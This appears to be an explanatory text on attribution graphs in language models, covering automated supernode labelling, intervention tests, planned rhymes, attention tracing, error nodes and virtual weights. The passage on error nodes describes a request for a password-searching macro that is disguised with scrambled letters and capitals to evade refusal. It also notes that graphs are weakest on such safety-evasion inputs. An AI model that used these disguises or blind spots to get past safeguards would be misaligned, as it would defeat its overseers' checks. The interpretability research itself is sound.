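Annotating one graph by hand can take one or two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried to form supernodes automatically by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues still listed automating this step as an open question. Three later methods use different evidence about what a feature does.

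Birardi and Paulo test features on new prompts. A language model identifies the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probe prompts about them with a similar sentence structure. Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles, depending on where it is active:

- It detects one particular word.
- It detects a family of related words.
- It represents a relationship and is active across much of the text.
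- It promotes a particular next word.

For example, one feature is weakly active on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so it might detect the word "is". On the probe prompts, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", and most strongly on a "the" just before "capital". The rules therefore label it "say capital". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

For the Dallas prompt, this method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotation of the same prompt grouped 21 features into five supernodes, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Including more features tends to raise both scores, so they are weak evidence of which grouping is better.

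Birardi and Paulo therefore also used the supernodes to change the model's answer. On prompts about 49 other states, they suppressed the features for the state in the prompt and added those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states with their own groups and for 38 with the human ones, a difference too small to favour either. Choosing features by influence alone worked for at most 6 states, and choosing them at random never worked.

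Across all pairs of states, the answer changed as intended in 72.8% of cases. The rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. The test was lenient, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked at the best strength found in a search.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, argue that short text examples are the wrong evidence for describing many units. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore describes each neuron with two lists. The first shows how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second shows how much the neuron contributed to each likely output.

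To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two. Similarities of 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs give 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects get a similarity of 0, because their output similarity is negative and is set to zero. ADAG averages these values over many prompts and then groups the neurons with spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into groups with strong internal links.

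With 64 groups on a set of questions about state capitals, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 10.3% of pairs for k-means. But the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and about 0 means overlapping ones.

One language model then describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's scores on each token or output. For eight groups, the average correlation between predicted and actual input scores was 0.77 with the automatic descriptions and 0.78 with human ones. For output scores, it was 0.81 with the automatic descriptions and 0.65 with human ones. The automatic descriptions had an advantage, since ADAG generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest correlation.

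The simplest method, from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), gives the whole task to a language model, GPT-5 mini. The model describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then uses the descriptions to group the features into supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. On 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the method produced a supernode for that step in 97. In two of the other three, the model overlooked the relevant features, and in the third, they were missing from the pruned graph.

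Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with ones made by people on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model had to pick the description of a supernode's member from a list of ten. It succeeded 81% of the time with automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features and 67% of the time with human groups. This test favours methods that group features by their descriptions, as theirs does, whereas people also group features that look different but do the same job on the prompt. In another test, the model had to pick out texts that activated the members, and it scored 82% with both kinds of group.

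The low cost makes it possible to search for interesting graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model choose ten, and found two worth presenting. In one, the model continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the prompt doesn't mention water. A longer continuation reads "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that the model was already representing the river. On arithmetic, however, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known steps, much like the labels people first gave those features.

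People still make many of the choices in these methods, such as which prompts to use and how heavily to prune. ADAG's users set the number of groups, and Birardi and Paulo wrote the rules that define the four roles. Patel and colleagues instructed the language model on what counts as a useful group and reviewed the final ten graphs themselves.

Someone also has to decide which property of a feature matters on a prompt. In the acronym graph, the description "the word 'digital'" is correct, but only the initial D matters. You can see this from the edges to the features that promote a D, but Patel and colleagues' method doesn't use edges when it forms groups.

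## How to test a graph by changing features

A path in an attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the local replacement model may reach its output by different steps. If the graph shows that feature A excites feature B and B promotes the token X, suppressing A in the original model should weaken B and make X less likely. Ameisen and colleagues test such predictions by changing features while the original model runs.

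### Constrained and iterative patching

The original model doesn't contain transcoder features, so we have to translate a change in a feature into a change in MLP outputs. Suppose the feature has activation a and a decoder vector d(ℓ) for each layer ℓ it writes to. To multiply its activation by M, we replace the MLP output at layer ℓ with

patched output(ℓ) = original output(ℓ) + (M − 1) × a × d(ℓ)

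Suppose the original output is (3, 1), the feature's activation is 2 and its decoder vector is (1, 0). Setting M = 0 removes the feature's contribution and gives a patched output of (1, 1). Setting M = −1 reverses the contribution and gives a patched output of (−1, 1).

The features of a cross-layer transcoder write to many layers, so a change to a feature has to cover a range of layers. In constrained patching, we compute the patched outputs for the whole range from an unmodified run and hold them fixed. After that range, the model runs normally, except that attention patterns keep their recorded values. We then measure the later features and the output.

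Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting. Suppose a feature accounts for 3 units of output at layer 2 and 3 at layer 3, and layer 3 computes its 3 units from layer 2's output. If we subtract 3 at layer 2 and let the model run, layer 3's output also falls by 3. Subtracting another 3 at layer 3 would lower its output by 6 in total, whereas constrained patching lowers it by exactly 3.

The drawback is that effects can't spread within the range. Suppose A is in layer 1, B in layer 4 and C in layer 9. If the range ends at layer 3, B responds to the change in A, and later layers can pass the effect on to C. If the range ends at layer 8, B's input still changes, but the outputs of layers 4 to 8 are fixed, so nothing reaches C through B. But a short range leaves out whatever A writes to later layers, so no single range captures the whole effect of a feature.

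Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, so a change in A can alter B and then C. It includes these indirect effects only as the transcoder computes them, and each round of encoding and decoding adds error. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a particular edge because it changes less apart from the feature being tested.

### Adding 36 and 59

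The graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a lookup feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. On the other path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed another lookup feature, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

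The model needs lookup features as an intermediate step to detect particular combinations of numbers, because a feature applies its threshold to a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a feature is active whenever the two numbers add up to 5. Its total inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must both be positive, say 2 and 1. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions in a different arrangement, so their inputs must also add up to 3, and at least one of them must be positive. The feature would therefore also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same argument applies to whatever input remains above it.

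To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of each supernode in turn. Reversing the features for numbers ending in 6 suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the magnitude path mostly intact. Reversing the magnitude features of either number suppressed the magnitude path and left the final-digit path mostly intact. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate in the original model.

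The changes in the answer are harder to interpret. With the "6" features suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "9" features should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues have no explanation for this and advise against reading much into such numerology. The tests therefore support the claim that the last digit has its own path, but they don't support a rule for what happens when one of its inputs is missing.

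A second experiment replaced the lookup feature instead of suppressing its inputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the same feature active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, which contain no explicit addition. The journal was founded in 1960 and volume 36 appeared in 1995, so predicting the year amounts to adding 36 to 59, for 1959, the year before the founding. When they replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output but changed the prediction through the sum features, which confirmed an indirect path.

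### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do so by first identifying the state, or by using a memorised link between the two cities. The graph has both kinds of path. One runs from "Dallas" through features for Texas to features that promote "Austin", where it meets a path from the word "capital". Another bypasses the Texas features.

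Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of any intervention. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features that promote the name of a capital, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is more convincing than suppression alone, because damaging the model can make it lose the right answer in many ways but is unlikely to make it name the capital of the substituted state. Other swaps also worked, although places that weren't US states needed stronger activation.

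As a control for their state swaps in Gemma 2 2B, Birardi and Paulo used random sets with the same number of features in each layer as the labelled set. The random sets almost never produced the intended capital, but in three of the four subject areas they suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did. An experiment that only shows the right answer becoming less likely is therefore weak evidence for a graph.

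Birardi and Paulo also let attention respond to the changes instead of freezing it. This makes their successes harder to attribute to the experimental setup, though frozen attention in the graphs may explain some of their failures.

### Planned rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected to find that Haiku improvised until the last word and only then looked for a rhyme, as a model that produces one token at a time could do.

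In the graph for "rabbit", the important features were instead active on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which promoted those words as the end of the next line. Suppressing features for the planned words on the line break, or adding features for other words or rhymes there, changed the probabilities for the final word. Of the tokens tested, the line break was the only one where suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" had an effect.

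The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between. In the graph for "like", they promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit". Lindsey and colleagues also added features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems and let Haiku write the whole second line. The line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. When they added "green" after "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", for instance, the line became "And all the world is wet and green."

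This shows that the features can control how a line ends, but it doesn't show how often Haiku uses them without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder lacked features for the words or Haiku hadn't planned them.

### Planning in open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. A representation must cause the model to produce both a particular later word (forward planning) and a context that suits that word (backward planning). Being able to read the later word from the model's activations isn't enough. For example, the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict, even though counting requires no plan.

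One study used per-layer transcoders to examine five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model chose "an" reliably, while the two smallest always chose "a". In the graph for the largest model, features for "accountant" fed into features that promote "an".

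Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong. The changes had almost no effect on examples that required "a", the more common article. Boosting random features never helped. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test with all other features frozen, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped. The features therefore work largely through the intermediate features in the graph, which an ordinary suppression test would not have shown.

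Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The largest models showed forward planning, switching to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial share given that the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed in only about 60% of couplets. But the words they wrote after this change made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning. Near the end of the second line, the models seemed to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word became active slightly earlier, such as those for "night" before the phrase "in the night".

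*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) also tested the role of the line break, but without transcoders. Ma and Rui used activation patching, which copies the model's internal state at one layer and token position from a run on one prompt into a run on another. They took the state from a couplet with a different rhyme and checked whether the second line adopted that rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the most effective position to patch moved from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching the line break at layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples, though with only five pairs of prompts, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break.

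In the other models they tested, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the line break had almost no effect. A simple linear readout could recover information about the coming rhyme from that position in both of these models, but the models kept using the rhyme word itself. The planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku is therefore not a general property of large language models, or even of all models that rhyme well.

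### Replications and a known circuit

In their 2025 review of replications, Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups reproduced many of the original findings on open models, including Gemma 2 2B, Llama and Qwen3 4B. The graphs generally made sense but had missing pieces and features nobody could interpret. The behaviours were often simpler than those in Haiku because the models were smaller. In some cases, error nodes made it impossible to trace the important paths.

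The capital example doesn't depend on transcoders. Arora and colleagues traced 50 such questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own neurons and found recognisable groups for "capital", "Dallas" and "say Austin". But individual neurons fit their labels only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes or detects words ending in "un".

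Research on addition shows a limit of replicating results with similar tools. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. The review notes that attribution graphs show lookup features instead, and suggests that transcoders break up the geometry because their training doesn't reward preserving it. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. If so, an intervention on the lookup features can work as predicted even though they aren't the units in which the model organises numbers.

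A more demanding check applies the method to a mechanism researchers already know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model must predict a year after 1711. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two co-authors found neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

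Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. It then varied the starting year and computed how much each influential feature directly promoted every possible ending. The results only partly matched the known circuit. Several features promoted later years, but one of the strongest promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of when the war began, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that started in 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 1711, like an entry in a lookup table. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

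The mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the features are wrong. Goodfire chose them from a single prompt and looked only at direct effects on the output, while the earlier study combined many prompts. Goodfire also made no interventions, so the comparison shows how similar the two descriptions are, but not which better predicts what happens when GPT-2's features change.

### Averages over 20 prompts

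Case studies can't show how reliable graphs are in general, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran two tests on a sample of 20 prompts. In the first, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using influence to prune graphs.

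In the second test, the researchers removed each feature over three layers, starting with the layer it reads from, and measured the relative change in every later feature. They compared these changes with the removed feature's influence on each later feature according to the graph, and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.72.

A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two sets of numbers. Suppose a graph ranks five features from 1 to 5 by influence, but by actual effect they rank 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5. The squared differences in rank add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and the correlation is

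1 − 6 × 6 / (5 × (25 − 1)) = 0.7

A value near 0.72 can therefore occur even when the most important feature ranks only third in the graph. In the three graphs that Ameisen and colleagues plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but no influence. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared influence with ablation effects in the image generator FLUX.1 and reports similar agreement.

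The correlation of 0.72 doesn't measure whether the graph gets the direction or size of an effect right. Influence has no sign, so the test also ignores whether a feature rose or fell. A graph that showed every excitation as an inhibition would get the same score. The predictions become much less accurate many layers after the change.

### What weakens the tests

Some of the agreement between the graph and the test results is built into the method. If we remove a feature, its contribution disappears from the residual stream, and the input to a later feature falls by exactly the weight of the edge between them. This follows from arithmetic on the transcoder's vectors, so it would hold even if the original model never used those vectors this way. Ameisen and colleagues call such direct effects nearly forced when attention is frozen, and they are guaranteed if the patching range also ends at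 the target feature's layer.

Suppose a graph shows a chain from feature A to B to C to the token X. If we suppress A, the drop in B is only weak evidence for the chain. The changes in C and X are more informative because they depend on how the original model's later layers respond. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

The choice of layers can also make a result look stronger. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect. If four ranges lowered a logit by 0.2, 0.5, 1.4 and 0.3, the reported effect would be 1.4, although the average is 0.6. Trying several ranges is reasonable because a badly placed range can block the path being tested. But the graph makes predictions for every range, and testing only the best one leaves most of those predictions unchecked. The 20-prompt test of feature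 pairs avoids this problem because it used the same rule for every feature.

Many interventions also push features beyond their natural values. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so the researchers set it to the negative of its original value or lower. To make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, Lindsey and colleagues added the synonym features at six times their activation on a real synonym prompt. The answer began to change at about four times that activation.

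Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strengths because their features capture only part of each mechanism. If a group of features carries a third of the information about Texas, removing it leaves two thirds in place, and a larger change has to make up for the rest. This explanation is plausible, but a very strong change may also put the model in a state that no text would produce, where its response reveals little about ordinary prompts. Changing random features at the same strength, as Hanna and Ameisen did, helps rule out that any large disturbance would have the same effect, but it doesn't show that the chosen features matter at their natural strength.

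The tests are also coarser than the graphs. Researchers usually change a whole supernode and check whether the activity of other supernodes rises or falls. A graph has a number for every edge between single features, and many of these numbers could be wrong even if the graph passes.

Finally, Lindsey and colleagues selected the cases they published. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as successes that each reveal only a small part of what the model does. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often Haiku reasons in two steps, or how likely a new graph is to be right. The selection doesn't undermine the claim that Haiku used features for Texas on the Dallas prompt, because the swap that produced "Sacramento" tested that claim directly.

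Researchers can limit such selection by choosing the target at random and committing to an explanation early. Dunefsky and colleagues did this in nine blind case studies of GPT-2 small. They picked random transcoder features and worked out what each one detects from its circuit, without looking at the text that activates it. A researcher who sees that text first might look only for connections that fit it. From one feature's circuit, they inferred that it detects a semicolon after a surname and a year, as in a list of academic citations.

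## What an attribution graph leaves out

Interventions test only the nodes and edges in a graph, so a graph can pass every test and still omit the step that determines the answer. This can happen because the method freezes attention, treats reconstruction errors as constants, shows only active features and covers only one prompt.

### Why attention went where it did

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text about visiting Aunt Sally, ending "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and Haiku completed it with "Sally". In their graph, strong edges run directly from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token to the output. The graph shows that Haiku copied the name, but not why its attention heads attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad". Earlier research had answered this question for tiny models with only attention layers, where some heads, called induction heads,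 attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

The graph for a multiple-choice question leaves out more. Asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer mainly to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year.

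One sign of this problem is that the main path copies a word from the prompt when the model could have copied other words in the same way. Another is that a word affects the answer but has little influence in the graph. For example, if changing the second "Aunt" to "Uncle" made Haiku stop answering "Sally", the second "Aunt" might be acting through attention.

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a method that fills part of this gap. It starts from the score that a head computes for each pair of positions:

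score = q · W k

Here q is the residual stream at the position that reads (the query side), k is the stream at the position it might read from (the key side), and W is a matrix of learned weights. The softmax function then turns a head's scores into its attention weights. If we write q and k as sums of features and multiply out, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Each pair contributes the product of its two activations and a fixed weight.

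Suppose the second "Aunt" has a feature for expecting an aunt's or uncle's name, with an activation of 2, and "Sally" has a feature for such names, with an activation of 3. If the weight for this pair of features is 0.5, the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. If a constant term on the query side also adds 1 for any first name, the total score is 4. "Sally" then gets an attention weight of 0.95 if the only other position has a score of 1, but only 0.5 if that position also has a score of 4. A full explanation therefore has to cover why the other scores are low. The method computes those scores too, including negative contributions, but researchers still have to look for important inhibition by hand.

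Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge. An edge between distant transcoder features can pass through many chains of heads. If each layer has ten heads and a path can also bypass them, four layers allow 11⁴ = 14,641 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and they can list each head's contribution separately. But edges then pass through the nonlinear MLP layers that transcoders had bypassed, so the attributions may hold only very close to the prompt. Two alternatives that put sparse features on the attention layers produced graphs dominated by error nodes.

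On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carry the name combine a rule for attending to any name with a rule for attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" from the score calculations of roughly 3–10% of the heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

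In the question about 1945, the important heads always attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context requires a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the role of these features by weakening them on option B and adding them to A or C. The heads explain how Haiku gets from the right year to the right letter, but not how the features become active on 1945. The features seem to combine information about the year with information from the question, but error nodes hide the question's contribution.

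The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected Haiku to retrieve the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish right from wrong sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23. An ordinary attribution graph would miss this mechanism because it adds up the contributions of all heads.

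The number of feature pairs is another difficulty. With 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 pairs for every pair of positions. Other methods try to make attention sparser. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with many small heads, called Lorsa heads, that each carry information along a single direction. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that show these heads as nodes alongside the transcoder features. Selecting a head lists the feature pairs that contributed most to where it attended.

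*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead, training it further until most of its attention connections have no effect. Across ten graphs, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. But these graphs explain the retrained model, which may not attend to the same things as the original.

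### What error nodes hide

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there, and the graph does not show what the error represents.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, someone asks Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and random capitals, and Haiku refuses. The graph shows features related to refusal at the start of the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what triggered the refusal.

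Errors are large on unusual inputs because training minimises the average error over mostly ordinary text. Suppose one new feature would remove an error of 1 on a pattern that occurs once in every million tokens, and another would remove an error of only 0.01 on a pattern that occurs once in every thousand. The first would lower the average error by 0.000001 and the second by 0.00001, so training favours the second. Graphs are therefore likely to be least informative about unusual inputs, including many attempts to get around a model's safety training.

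A low completeness score is a warning sign, but a graph can score fairly high even if its errors are concentrated on the most important tokens. It therefore helps to check which tokens the error nodes are on and whether the strongest paths from the output lead back to those nodes.

Some evidence about what such errors contain comes from sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict an autoencoder's error from the activation vector it was reconstructing. A linear function could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length, so the errors are far from random noise.

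If a linear function can predict the error from the activation vector, that doesn't necessarily mean the dictionary lacks features. If an autoencoder found every feature but gave each only 80% of its true strength, the error would be 0.2 times the activation vector, which a linear function predicts perfectly. A linear function could also predict the error if the dictionary lacked one feature whose direction was at right angles to all the others, because the error would be the part of the vector along that direction. To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to look at what the errors vary with.

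Ameisen and colleagues found that a larger dictionary of features made graphs more complete, with diminishing returns. Engels and colleagues found that larger autoencoders mostly have large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding features may shrink the errors without changing where they occur. They also tried to reduce the half of the error that a linear function can't predict. Searching for the best active features on each input, instead of letting the encoder choose them, helped only slightly. Using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers helped more, which suggests that some of what one dictionary misses is present in another.

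### When a feature's absence matters

Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in questions about people, and features for known names suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, it matters that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph omits them.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and gets an input of 3 from the rest of the prompt. With the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin", the input stays at 3, so the feature is active. With "Michael Jordan", features for a known name add −4, which lowers the input to −1 and makes the feature inactive. The graph then omits the feature and the −4 edge into it. Another name might be familiar enough to add −2.5, even though the model has no other information about the person. The input would be 0.5, still below the threshold, so the model may make up an answer. The graph would show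 what promoted that answer, but not what suppressed the "can't answer" feature.

The omission of inactive features is hard to spot because nothing in the graph marks it. The best clue is the reader's question, since an explanation of why a model didn't refuse, hedge or choose another answer may depend on an inactive feature.

To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of every pair. Using several pairs helps to exclude features that reflect only one of the names. For instance, a basketball feature might be active for Michael Jordan but not for either name in a pair about novelists. Once the researchers identify a relevant inactive feature, they can add it to the graph.

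An inactive feature's edges can still be informative, because they add up to the feature's input, not its activation. In the example, the activation is 0 for Michael Jordan, but the input of −1 is still the sum of 3 and −4. *DifFRACT* uses this property when tracing circuits in an image generator.

Comparing prompts requires a guess about what matters, which gives up one of the method's main attractions, being able to explore a graph without a hypothesis. To avoid guessing, Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off each active feature in turn and seeing which inactive features become active. But this could miss suppression by several features at once. If two known-name features each added −4 to the input of the "can't answer" feature, removing either would leave an input of 3 − 4 = −1, and the "can't answer" feature would stay inactive.

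### From one prompt to all prompts

Each attribution graph covers one prompt, so a single graph is weak evidence for a claim about what a model does in general. Drawing many graphs helps, but similar prompts often activate different features, which makes the graphs hard to combine.

Transcoders offer another option because some of the connections between their features don't depend on the prompt. The virtual weight from a source feature s to a later target feature t is

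V = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers before t reads) · (encoder vector of t)

If s writes (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.2) at three such layers, the sum is (1.5, 0.2). With an encoder vector of (0.5, 1), the virtual weight is 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95. This weight covers only the direct route through the residual stream at one token position. Effects that pass through attention also depend on where the heads attend on each prompt.

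Many virtual weights reflect interference, meaning connections that exist only because features share a limited space. In the earlier toy case of three features and two neurons, the directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5 even if the features are unrelated. A large transcoder has millions of features that read from and write to a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features seemed unrelated to games.

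In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference weights in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. When they trained two such networks from different random starts, the weights that helped with the task were similar in both, but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them.

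In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a trained one-layer transformer. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

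The surest way to identify interference is to remove each weight and measure whether the model's predictions get better or worse. This takes a lot of compute even for a tiny model, and a transcoder with 30 million features, like the largest one for Haiku, has about 450 trillion pairs of features. Researchers therefore need a test that takes less compute.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

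Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together in real text. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = V × (average of aₛ × aₜ) / (average of aₜ)

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target. Tokens on which the target is strongly active count more, because weak activations are often polysemantic. The table shows how this works for a target with activations of 0, 0, 4 and 2 on four tokens, which average 1.5.

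| Source | Virtual weight | Activations on the four tokens | Average product with target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unrelated feature | 2 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: related feature | 0.5 | 0, 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| C: feature that is always active | 0.05 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 60 | 2 |
| D: feature that suppresses the target | −4 | 2, 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes A, which has a large virtual weight but is never active together with the target. For the game feature, ranking connections by TWERA also removed many unrelated features and kept some sensible ones, including a feature for ultimate frisbee.

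C and D show two of TWERA's faults. C's virtual weight is only a tenth of B's, but C ranks higher because it is strongly active everywhere. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections with tiny virtual weights and high TWERA values, so the method does more than filter out interference. D gets a value of 0 because it keeps the target from activating, so the two are never active together. For the same reason, a global circuit could omit the way known names suppress "can't answer" features.

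*Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that TWERA depends on the dataset used to measure co-activation, so its values no longer come from the weights alone. A connection that matters only in legal documents would get a low value if the dataset contained few of them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divides a model's weight matrices into components instead of using transcoders. It scores connections similarly, multiplying the alignment of two components by how much they participate on the same data, so its scores also depend on the dataset.

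Turner and colleagues suspect that a readable account of the whole model requires better units, not a better way of ranking the connections. They scored virtual weights by their estimated effect on the output probabilities and got results quite similar to TWERA's. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. But that still left about 100 million of the expanded model's 331 million virtual weights, while the original model had only 2.9 million parameters. They estimate that even with a perfect ranking, preserving 90% of the total benefit would require 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million.

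Virtual weights are easier to interpret within a narrow subject. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts, which left 2,931 in the 18-layer model. Most connections among these features made sense. In Haiku, for example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for saying a number that ends in 5. Virtual weights like these give a more general account of addition than the graph for "36+59", although they still leave out effects that pass through attention.

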